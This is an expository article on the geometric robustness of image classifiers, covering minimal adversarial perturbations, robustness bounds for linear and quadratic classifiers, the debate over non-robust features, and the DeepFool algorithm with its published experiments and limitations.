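# Geometric robustness of image classifiers: the smallest change that alters the label

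## What it means for a classifier to be robust at an image

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a label, such as "whale" or "turtle". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with weights tuned on example images. People usually judge a classifier by how often it mislabels images it wasn't trained on. Robustness instead measures how far one can alter an image before its label changes. From 2015 on, Alhussein Fawzi, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard, then at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, studied robustness with various co-authors as a problem in geometry. In their account, an image is a point in a high-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions with one label each, and its robustness at an image is the distance from that point to the edge of its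 region.

### Images, scores and norms

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector x of d = 784 brightness values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 150,528. The classifier computes a score for each class from x, and the label f(x) is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal.

Changing pixel values means adding a vector r to x, and a norm measures the size of r. The l2 norm, ‖r‖₂, is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest absolute value of any entry. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and all 784 pixels of a small image are raised by 0.01. The l-infinity norm of that change is 0.01 and its l2 norm is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. If a single pixel is raised by 0.28 instead, both norms are 0.28. The two changes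 have the same l2 norm, but their l-infinity norms differ by a factor of 28. This is the largest possible factor in 784 dimensions, because ‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ √d ‖r‖∞ for every vector r with d entries.

### The minimal perturbation

Not every alteration is a matter of adding numbers to pixels. A camera can tilt, for instance. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a review of the early work, therefore gave a definition that covers pixel changes and rotations alike. One first fixes a set R of admissible perturbations. An operator Tᵣ applies the perturbation r to an image, and a metric on R gives each perturbation a size ‖r‖. The minimal perturbation at x is then the solution of

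minimise ‖r‖ over all r in R, subject to f(Tᵣ(x)) ≠ f(x).

For pixel changes, R contains every vector with d entries and Tᵣ(x) is x + r. For rotations, R is a set of angles and Tᵣ rotates the image by the angle r. A point on the boundary has two top labels, and researchers usually count reaching it as a change of label.

Pointwise robustness is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label a classifier f gives to an image. Global robustness is the average pointwise robustness over the data distribution, the probability distribution that images are drawn from. Risk is the probability that f(x) differs from the true label y(x) for an image x drawn from this distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of natural images exactly, so researchers estimate global robustness and risk from a finite set of images.

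The definition of robustness, unlike that of risk, does not use the true label y(x). A classifier that gives every image the same label is therefore perfectly robust but useless, as Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) point out in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. A classifier can also have zero risk and almost no robustness, as in a toy problem with striped images. High global robustness is therefore desirable only when risk is also low.

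Global robustness also differs from the margin of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. The margin is the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary, whereas global robustness is an average, so a few images very close to the boundary barely affect it.

The search for a minimal perturbation covers all of R, so the altered image need not resemble anything a camera would record. A classifier labels every vector in the space, including television static, and its boundary passes through regions that contain no natural images. Errors in those regions do not add to the risk, because images from the data distribution never fall there, but they can lie very close to a natural image and so determine its pointwise robustness. The distance to such an error may have little practical relevance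 for accidental disturbances. It matters more when someone alters images on purpose, or when a researcher wants to know what the classifier has learned to rely on.

### The distance in the simplest case

When R contains every additive change, the minimal perturbation is called the adversarial perturbation, r*. It has an exact formula for an affine classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values plus constants.

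With two classes a single score w·x + b is enough, and its sign gives the label. The boundary is the flat surface on which w·x + b = 0. To reach that surface from x, a perturbation r must satisfy w·r = −(w·x + b). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits |w·r| to at most ‖w‖₂ ‖r‖₂, so every perturbation that reaches the surface has length at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Only a vector parallel to w attains this minimum, and hence

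r* = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖₂².

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the formula for a linear classifier with several classes. Each rival class has a flat surface where its score equals that of the current label. The distance from the image to that surface is the gap between the two scores divided by the l2 norm of the difference between the two weight vectors. The pointwise robustness is the smallest of these distances.

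Take an "image" of just two pixels, x = (1, 1), and three classes with these scores:

- A: 4x₁ + 4x₂, which equals 8 at x
- B: x₁ + 2, which equals 3
- C: 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, which equals 6

The label is A, and C has the second-highest score. The gap between A and C is 2 and their weights differ by (0, 1), a vector of length 1, so the distance to C is 2. The gap between A and B is 5, but their weights differ by (3, 4), a vector of length 5, so the distance to B is only 1. B is therefore the closest class even though it has the lowest score. The formula gives r* = (−0.6, −0.8), which moves the image to (0.4, 0.2), where A and B both score 2.4 and C scores 1.2.

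In the l-infinity norm, the same reasoning holds, but the denominator is the l1 norm of the weight differences (the sum of their absolute values). The distance to B becomes 5/7, or about 0.71, and the minimal perturbation lowers both pixels by that amount. The direction of the minimal perturbation depends on the norm, so the Euclidean length of this one, about 1.01, is slightly more than that of r*.

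The formula also shows how a change too faint to notice can flip a label. Suppose the weights of two classes differ by +1 or −1 at each of 784 pixels, and the score gap is 28. The l2 distance is 28/28 = 1. The l-infinity distance is 28/784, about 0.036, so shifting each pixel by less than 4 per cent of the brightness range closes the gap if every shift has the right sign.

A deep network has no such closed formula, so the DeepFool algorithm approaches its boundary through a series of affine approximations. Under the l2 norm, the length of r* is still the Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary, and r* still meets the boundary at a right angle. Fawzi and colleagues built much of their 2017 review on these two facts.

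The first follows directly from the definition. For the second, imagine a ball centred on x that grows until it first touches the boundary. The ball lies entirely on one side of the boundary, so the two surfaces share a tangent plane at the point of contact (if the boundary is smooth there). The radius to that point is r*, and a ball's radius is perpendicular to the tangent plane where it meets the surface. In the two-pixel example, r* is parallel to (3, 4), the direction perpendicular to the line between A and B. The l-infinity solution has two equal entries, so it is not parallel to (3, 4). It differs because an l-infinity "ball" is a cube, which typically touches a slanted surface at a corner.

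The smallest adversarial perturbation therefore gives both the distance to the decision boundary and the direction the boundary faces at its closest point. It does not show how the boundary curves beyond that point, and this curvature determines several other kinds of robustness.

### The finding of 2013

Interest in these distances goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). Arguments for deep learning at the time assumed that any image close enough to a correctly labelled one would receive the same label. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues picked an image and a wrong label and looked for the smallest l2 change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change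 and the network's loss on the wrong label, adjusting the weighting by a line search.

The method worked on every network and every image tested, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. The networks included AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs from 2012. A smaller network for handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 200 units, mislabelled 1.54 per cent of test images. Perturbations with an average root-mean-square change of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. The direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size, since Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than four times as strong, produced errors on only 4.3 per cent of images.

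The errors were also hard to explain as accidents of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the digit images into two halves and trained networks on each. They took perturbations computed for a network trained on the first half, enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel, and tested the perturbed images on a network of the same design trained on the second half. That network mislabelled 43 per cent of them, compared with 2.7 per cent of images with Gaussian noise of the same strength.

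*Intriguing properties of neural networks* tentatively suggests why a network can label new images so well and yet give a wrong answer close to practically every one of them. The misclassified images may be extremely improbable but lie everywhere, much as rational numbers lie between all other numbers. The paper says that how often such images occur is not deeply understood. It also computes upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. Small bounds would have ruled the phenomenon out. The bounds were between 2.75 and 11 per layer, and they multiply from layer to layer, but a large upper bound does not show that a bad perturbation exists.

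Risk and robustness are defined separately, and a classifier can have both low risk and low robustness. This explains part of the puzzle, but not why the distances are so short. The 2013 results, measured on the networks of that time, suggested that depth is not the only reason. A linear classifier of digits needed an average change of 0.062, about the same as the networks. Very strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, raised the figure to 0.14, but also raised the test error from 7.4 to 20 per cent. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) also stressed that linear classifiers have this problem. The affine case, where the distance is known exactly, was therefore a sensible starting point for a theory.

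### How small is small

Averages from different papers are not always on the same scale. The figure of 0.065 above is an l2 length divided by √d, so multiplying it by √d, here 28, gives a distance of 1.82. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each distance by the norm of the image, while the 2017 review leaves distances undivided. The definitions also differ. The 2013 paper measured the change needed to make a label wrong, which is zero for an image that the classifier already mislabels. Fawzi and his co-authors measure the change needed to alter the label, whether or not it was right, which gives an equal or larger distance.

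A deeper difficulty is that no norm measures what a person sees. Ideally, there would be a threshold below which no change could turn a picture into a picture of something else, and a classifier would count as not robust if a change below it flipped the label. In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues compared the thresholds then in use. The 2013 paper had not derived one. Goodfellow and his co-authors used the l-infinity norm and, in principle, set the threshold at the precision of a pixel, 1/255 of the brightness range, but in practice they allowed much larger changes. Fawzi and his colleagues proposed a tenth of the average l2 distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class. In their test with the digits 4 and 5, that average distance was 0.72, which put the threshold at 0.072. They called a linear classifier with a global robustness of 0.08 highly non-robust, although its robustness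 was slightly above the threshold.

They also disputed Goodfellow's argument for the l-infinity norm. He had observed that an l2 ball of radius 3.96 around a handwritten 3 can contain a natural 7, while an l-infinity ball of radius 3.96/28, or 0.14, prevents such changes of class. But the second ball lies inside the first and fills a tiny fraction of its volume, so it was bound to contain fewer images of other classes. An l-infinity ball of equal volume would need a radius of about 0.3. Even at equal volume, they thought l-infinity was probably the better choice for digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. They found it the worse choice for faint grey drawings of sports balls. Any two drawings differed by less than 0.11 at every pixel, so an l-infinity limit of 0.11 allowed a basketball to be changed into a football. They concluded that the right norm depends on the application,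 and that a robustness figure means little unless its norm is stated.

### One definition, several tests

The remaining choice is R. Enlarging R never lengthens the minimal perturbation, because the search has more candidates. Adversarial robustness admits every additive change, so no other additive test at the same image and in the same norm can give a lower value. Semirandom noise restricts the perturbation to a subspace of dimension m, which gives random noise when m = 1 and the adversarial case when m = d. Universal perturbations fit this definition less well, because a single vector has to change the labels of most images at once. The condition is therefore a probability over the whole data distribution, and there is no separate minimum for each image.

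| Kind of robustness | Admissible perturbations R | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Every vector with d entries, added to the image | Usually l2, sometimes l-infinity |
| Random noise | Multiples of one direction drawn uniformly at random | l2 |
| Semirandom noise | Vectors in a randomly drawn subspace of dimension m | l2 |
| Universal | Every vector with d entries, the same one for all images | l2 or l-infinity |
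| Geometric transformations | Rotations, shifts, changes of scale and combinations of them | Geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path through transformed versions of the image |

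## Striped images: perfect accuracy with almost no robustness

Fawzi and colleagues devised a toy problem with striped images to separate risk from robustness. Each image is a square of √d by √d pixels with one bright line from edge to edge. In class +1, the line is vertical and has pixel value 1 + a on a background of a, where a is a small positive number. In class −1, the line is horizontal and has pixel value 1 − a on a background of −a. The line has √d possible positions in each class, so there are only 2√d images. A person would sort them by the direction of the line. Adding up the pixel values works just as well, because images in class +1 are slightly brighter throughout.

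### Sorting by brightness

A linear classifier can use the total brightness. Its score is the sum of all pixel values divided by √d, minus 1, and it predicts class +1 when the score is positive.

When d = 25 and a = 0.02, a vertical image has five pixels at 1.02 and twenty at 0.02. These add up to 5.5, so its score is 5.5/5 − 1 = 0.1. A horizontal image has five pixels at 0.98 and twenty at −0.02, which add up to 4.5 and give a score of −0.1. The classifier labels all ten images correctly, so its risk is zero.

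The classifier's 25 weights are each 1/5, so its weight vector has length 1 and the distance from an image to the decision boundary is the absolute value of its score, 0.1. In general, this distance is a√d. The adversarial perturbation of a vertical image lowers every pixel by 0.02, which leaves an equally vertical line on a perfectly black background. Halving a halves the global robustness and leaves the risk at zero, so the robustness can be arbitrarily small. The classifier fails only at a = 0, where the two classes have the same mean image, so no linear classifier can separate them.

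### Sorting by orientation

For images of two by two pixels, Fawzi and colleagues also give a quadratic classifier. Let x₁ and x₂ be the left column, from top to bottom, and x₃ and x₄ the right column. The score is

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

Each bracket is the difference between two diagonally opposite pixels, so the constant a cancels. A vertical line makes both brackets 1 or both −1, and the score is 1. A horizontal line gives them opposite signs, and the score is −1.

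The score reaches zero only when the two pixels of some diagonal pair become equal. They start 1 apart, and the smallest change that makes them equal moves each by 1/2. This change has length 1/√2, or about 0.71, regardless of a. With a = 0.05, the linear classifier would again have a robustness of 0.1, about a seventh as much. The perturbed image also looks different, since one pixel of the line has faded to half its brightness and a pixel beside it has brightened.

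Both classifiers have zero risk, so measuring their accuracy on these images cannot distinguish them. Fawzi and colleagues used robustness to measure the strength of the concept a classifier has learned, and by that measure orientation is a much stronger concept than brightness.

### Bounds from the average score

A better linear classifier might exist for the stripes, or a better quadratic one. To settle such questions, Fawzi and colleagues looked for upper bounds on the global robustness of every classifier in a family, whatever the training method. Let s(x) be the score. They assume that a score near zero means a boundary nearby: the distance from x to the boundary is at most τ|s(x)|^γ, for some τ > 0 and some γ between 0 and 1. It then follows that

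global robustness ≤ 4^(1−γ) τ (p₊E₊[s] − p₋E₋[s] + 2 max|s| × risk)^γ.

Here p₊ and p₋ are the proportions of the two classes, and E₊ and E₋ are averages over each class. The expression in brackets is an upper bound on the average size of the score. If every image is correctly labelled, the first two terms add up to this average, because the size of the score is the score itself in class +1 and its negative in class −1. Mislabelled images enter the sum with the wrong sign, and the risk term compensates for this.

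Mathematicians had already proved inequalities of the assumed kind for broad families of functions, including piecewise linear ones, for which γ = 1. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, but Fawzi and colleagues had no explicit τ for them and left a bound for deep networks to future work.

For a linear classifier with weights w, τ is 1/‖w‖₂ and γ is 1. The bound becomes

global robustness ≤ ‖p₊m₊ − p₋m₋‖₂ + M(|p₊ − p₋| + 4 × risk),

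where m₊ and m₋ are the mean images of the classes and M is the greatest length of any image. The first term is the distinguishability of the classes for linear classifiers. If the classes are equally common, it is half the distance between their mean images.

The reason is easiest to see at zero risk with equally common classes. Signed distance to a flat boundary is a linear function of the image, so its average over a class equals the signed distance of the class's mean image. Every image lies on its correct side, so the signed distances within each class have the same sign, and the global robustness is the average of the distances from the two mean images to the boundary. The mean images lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so these two distances add up to no more than the distance between the mean images. The global robustness is therefore at most half that distance, and an accurate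 linear classifier can have little robustness when the class means are nearly equal.

The striped classes differ by 2a at every pixel of their mean images, a distance of 2a√d. Half of this is a√d, exactly what the brightness classifier achieves, so no linear classifier with zero risk is more robust. (Against random noise it does far better, by a factor that grows as √d.)

For quadratic classifiers the score is xᵀAx, with A a symmetric matrix. A must have eigenvalues of both signs, and its largest and smallest eigenvalues may differ in size by a factor of at most K. The average score now depends on products of pixels. Let C₊ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ over class +1, and C₋ the same for class −1. Then

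global robustness ≤ 2√(K‖p₊C₊ − p₋C₋‖* + 2KM² × risk),

where ‖·‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. (The paper prints M in place of M², which is correct for images of length at most 1, such as those in its experiments.) Distinguishability here is the difference between the second-order statistics of the classes. If it is small, an accurate classifier's scores are small on average relative to A, and small scores again mean a boundary nearby.

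In the two-by-two problem, the nuclear norm of C₊ − C₋ is 2 + 8a, while the distance between the mean images is only 4a. As a shrinks to zero, the quadratic bound falls only to 2, because pixels in the same column are bright together in one class and pixels in the same row are bright together in the other. The orientation classifier's actual robustness is 0.71. A large bound allows a robust classifier but does not guarantee one. Each of these bounds applies to a single family of classifiers, unlike later limits that hold for every classifier on certain data distributions.

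### Digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues then trained support vector machines on real images, some to tell handwritten 4s from 5s (2,000 training images) and others to tell aeroplanes from cars in small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection (1,000 training images). They scaled every image to length 1. The classifiers were linear, quadratic, cubic or Gaussian-kernel. A Gaussian-kernel classifier's score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on training images, and narrower bumps allow a more flexible boundary. The search for perturbations could miss the smallest one, so the robustness figures are upper estimates.

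| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: global robustness | Photographs: test error | Photographs: global robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian kernel, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| Gaussian kernel, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, the more flexible classifiers were both more accurate and more robust, and the best was four times as robust as the linear one. Its robustness was 0.32, a substantial fraction of the average distance to the nearest digit of the other class, which was 0.72. On the photographs, where the corresponding distance was 0.39, greater flexibility brought almost no improvement, and the quadratic classifier was slightly less robust than the linear one.

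For linear classifiers, the distinguishability measure was lower on the photographs (0.06) than on the digits (0.14), as expected. But the full bound also includes the risk, which is large on real data. The linear classifier mislabelled 14.5 per cent of its training photographs. With M = 1 and equally common classes, the bound is 0.06 + 4 × 0.145 = 0.64, which is more than the distance between the classes, so the theorem doesn't explain the measured robustness of 0.04. For quadratic classifiers, the distinguishability term alone was 0.87 on the photographs, about thirty times the trained classifier's measured robustness.

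Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are fragile because they are too inflexible for the task. They looked for the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, stopping the training early where necessary so that each network had an error of about 35 per cent. Adding a second layer raised robustness considerably, but a third raised it only slightly. Widening a one-layer network from 10 to 100 feature maps made almost no difference. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a change of about 0.3 per cent of the image's length was enough to alter the label given by either of two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

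### Flexible and still fragile

Those last networks are a problem for the explanation because they are far more flexible than any polynomial of degree three, yet still very fragile. Their fragility could still fit the explanation if ImageNet is a harder task that demands even more flexibility. That can't be checked without a separate measure of flexibility, which the paper acknowledges is hard to quantify for neural networks.

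A more direct test keeps the network design fixed and varies the training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, did this with the 50-layer network ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, it labelled 95.25 per cent of test images correctly, but none when an attacker could add a perturbation of l2 norm up to 0.5. After adversarial training, in which the network learns from images perturbed to raise its loss, the same design scored 90.83 per cent on clean images and 70.90 per cent under attack. The family therefore contains a much more robust classifier that ordinary training did not find. The comparison does not show whether the family contains one that is equally robust with no loss of accuracy.

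The striped images suggest why training might miss a robust classifier. A linear classifier can't be robust on this task because it is too inflexible. A classifier with both linear and quadratic terms could use either brightness or orientation, but training that rewards only accuracy doesn't favour orientation, the more robust choice.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, also blamed the training, but in a different way. They first disputed Goodfellow's argument that tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in a linear score. They argued that the score itself also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the change to the score stays the same. When they enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the l2 norm of the change needed to fool a linear classifier on 99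 per cent of them rose from 4.6 to 31. This rise was roughly in proportion to the side of the image, so the change per pixel stayed almost the same.

Their explanation is that the data occupy only a thin part of image space, and the boundary extends beyond it. If the images barely vary along some direction, the boundary can tilt in that direction until it lies almost flat against the data and still separate the classes. In an example with normally distributed data, the variance is 1 along one axis and one millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the thin axis changes only 0.2 per cent of the labels. If that axis is perpendicular to the line between the class means, the tilt also cuts the distance from the means to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

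Tanay and Griffin measure tilt by the deviation angle, the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line that joins the two class means. Consistent with the linear bound, the global robustness of an error-free linear classifier with equally common classes is half the distance between the means multiplied by the cosine of the deviation angle. Robustness is therefore small when the means are close or the tilt is steep. The brightness classifier's weight vector is parallel to the line between the means, so its deviation angle is zero and tilt does not contribute to its fragility.

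Tilt did matter when Tanay and Griffin trained linear support vector machines on 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation. The deviation angle rose from about 4 degrees under the strongest to about 83 degrees under the weakest, where the cosine is only an eighth. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. Under weak regularisation it rose as training error approached zero, and the weights leaned towards directions of low variance and looked like noise. The resulting perturbations were faint, with fine, meaningless detail, much like those that fool deep networks. Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that a curved version of this overfitting occurs in deep networks.

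One of their own results does not fit this explanation well. When they rescaled each pixel by its spread before training and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, test error fell slightly to 1.2 per cent, yet the deviation angle was about 86 degrees. A classifier with a steep tilt can evidently still perform well on new images. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, kept the geometric explanation and conjectured that adversarial training helps by removing the tilt along directions of low variance.

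### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues rejected the idea that overfitting is the cause. They define a feature as a function g that maps an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is positive, where x is an image and y is its true label, +1 or −1. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each image, within a set limit, to make y·g(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

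For example, the scaled total brightness g equals y on every striped image, so the average of y·g is 1, the highest possible value. A perturbation of length a√d brings y·g to 0, and one of length 2a√d brings it to −1.

To find out whether networks use such features on real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a target class and added a perturbation of l2 norm at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network assign it to that class. They then gave the image the target label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and labels, and tested it on unaltered test images.

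With random target classes, the new network labelled 63.3 per cent of images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a second version, each class had a fixed target, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7 per cent right. The perturbations must have carried information about what the target classes look like to a network, which meaningless quirks of the first network could not have supplied.

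They also filtered in the opposite direction, constructing images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4 per cent accuracy on clean images and 21.85 per cent under perturbations of up to 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images had given zero accuracy under the same perturbations.

These results count against overfitting as an explanation, but not against the geometry of tilting. Tanay and Griffin had allowed for tilts that improve accuracy and noted that, on some problems, these could produce strong adversarial examples. A direction in which images vary little but which genuinely predicts the label would be both a non-robust feature and a reason to tilt. Ilyas and colleagues similarly proved that, for two normally distributed classes with a given total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the data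 vary equally in all directions.

### Replies, and the two kinds of adversarial example

Gabriel Goh, whose comments Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that robust features leak slightly into the relabelled images with random targets and account for a small part of the accuracy. This objection applies less to the version with fixed targets, where any robust features would push the new network towards wrong answers. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features may be small, highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the contrast between brightness and orientation in the striped images is too simple a model for photographs.

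*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues had shown the features' value only for training with labels, which is also how the features were produced.

In reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that don't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. So adversarial examples can exist without being caused by any useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, and that this cause will persist until training discourages networks from using those features.

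Researchers still debate this distinction. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use non-robust features and appear to be blind spots of one set of weights. It criticises the 2019 theory for leaving them out. Pointwise robustness cannot separate these bugs from examples that directly use non-robust features, because it is only a distance.

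## DeepFool: measuring the distance to the decision boundary

Even the distance is hard to compute for a deep network, because the network applies a nonlinear operation at every layer and the affine formula no longer holds. In a common design, each unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The network is then affine within each of a vast number of small regions, but the weights differ between regions, so the boundary consists of flat pieces joined at angles. Smoother units give a curved boundary. In both cases, the images with a different label form an irregular set, and the point of that set closest to x could be anywhere on its edge. The gradient of a score, which lists its slope with respect to each pixel, describes the network only near the current image.

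Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues dealt with this by applying the affine formula repeatedly, each time from a new point.

### The algorithm

DeepFool starts at the image x and proceeds as follows:

1. For each rival class, compute the gap between the score of the original label and the score of the rival. Also compute w, the rival's gradient minus the gradient of the original label.
2. Treat all the scores as affine, with these gradients as their weights. The distance to the boundary with each rival is then gap / ‖w‖₂.
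3. Choose the rival with the smallest distance and add the vector gap × w / ‖w‖₂² to the image.
4. If the label has not changed, return to step 1 from the new point.
5. Add up all the steps and multiply the sum by 1.02.

The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, where two classes have equal scores, so DeepFool enlarges the total perturbation by 2 per cent to move the image across.

Suppose a network gives an image scores of 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so its label is A. The gap to B is 1 and the gradients of the A and B scores differ by a vector of length 1, so the estimated distance to the boundary with B is 1/1 = 1. The gap to C is 2, but the gradients differ by a vector of length 4, so the estimated distance to the boundary with C is 2/4 = 0.5. DeepFool therefore moves the image 0.5 towards C, even though B has the second-highest score. If the network were affine, the scores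 for A and C would now be equal. Suppose instead that a gap of 0.3 remains, the gradients now differ by a vector of length 3, and the boundary with B is still further away than the one with C. The next step then has length 0.3/3 = 0.1. If both steps point the same way, the total is 0.6, or 0.612 after the 2% overshoot.

With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function, applied to many variables. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves that the two-class steps converge to the boundary if the boundary is close enough to the image and the gradient around the image changes slowly and stays well away from zero. The proof doesn't show that the steps converge to the nearest point of the boundary. The original DeepFool paper says that the algorithm is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

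### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks on handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet. They compared DeepFool with Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 method and with Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in the direction that raises the network's loss. The table gives the average l2 length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, with the computing time per image in brackets.

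| Network | Test error | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | 2013 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 1% | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, digits | 1.7% | 0.11 (0.05 s) | 0.39 (0.01 s) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
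| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not reported |

DeepFool was more than thirty times as fast as the 2013 method, typically needed fewer than three steps, and found perturbations 4 to 23 per cent smaller. The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a 2015 laptop. DeepFool's speed allowed the first measurement of this kind on ImageNet, where changes averaging about 1/370 and 1/530 of the image's length were enough to alter the label. The paper's text gives 1/1000, which is smaller than the averages it reports. On both sets of photographs, the more accurate network was less robust.

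The comparison with the fast gradient sign method favours DeepFool in two ways. The fast gradient sign method needs a fixed step size, and the experimenters chose the smallest one that changed the labels of 90 per cent of the images. Its figure therefore reflects the harder images, whereas DeepFool's is an average of individual distances. The fast gradient sign method also changes every pixel by the same amount, which is a poor way to keep the l2 norm small. When the experimenters adapted DeepFool to the l-infinity norm and repeated the comparison on the digits and CIFAR-10, its perturbations were two to three times smaller, rather than four to five times.

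### Training on the perturbed images

The same paper used DeepFool to improve networks, training the digit and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes on only perturbed training images. With DeepFool's perturbations, robustness rose by about 50 per cent for the digit networks and about 40 per cent for Network in Network, and test error fell slightly in all four networks. When the perturbations came from the fast gradient sign method, test error rose in all four, from 1 to 4.4 per cent for LeNet on digits, and robustness sometimes fell.

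Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the larger perturbations were changing the digits themselves, so that the network was learning from wrong labels. To test this, they trained networks on images with DeepFool's perturbations doubled and tripled. These networks were less robust, and some of the enlarged perturbations visibly turned a 1 into a 7.

A poor measuring method can also hide the effects of training. In another run, the experimenters trained Network in Network on fast-gradient-sign images and tracked its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool measured a drop in robustness after the first pass. The fast gradient sign method did not show this drop, and it overstated the later gains.

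### Every search gives an upper bound

The same concern applies to DeepFool. The adversarial perturbation r* is the shortest one that changes the label, so the length that a search returns is an upper bound on the pointwise robustness. Further searching may lower this bound, and a failed search does not show that no such perturbation exists. Part of the 50 per cent gain could therefore have arisen because DeepFool became worse at finding short perturbations for those networks.

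A classifier of two-pixel images shows how a search can go wrong. Let the sign of this score give the label:

5 − 5x₁ − 12 max(0, x₂ − 0.125).

At the black image, x = (0, 0), a small change to the second pixel doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is (−5, 0). DeepFool raises the first pixel by 1, reaches the boundary in one step, and returns a distance of 1 before the overshoot. But once the second pixel exceeds 0.125, raising it further lowers the score faster than raising the first pixel does. The boundary in that region is the line 5x₁ + 12x₂ = 6.5, which is 6.5/13 = 0.5 from the black image, so the true distance is half of DeepFool's estimate.

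The perturbation DeepFool finds in this example ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. The smallest perturbation that changes the label always has these two properties, provided the boundary is smooth where the perturbation meets it, but a perturbation can have both without being the smallest.

### Stronger searches

On larger networks, DeepFool's perturbations often overshoot the decision boundary and aren't perpendicular to it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues gradually shortened its perturbations of CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18 network. A minimal perturbation should stop changing the label as soon as it gets any shorter, but most of DeepFool's still changed it until they were about a tenth shorter. Their direction was further from ideal. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary should be 1, but it was 0.89 for a small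 LeNet and only 0.14 for ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees.

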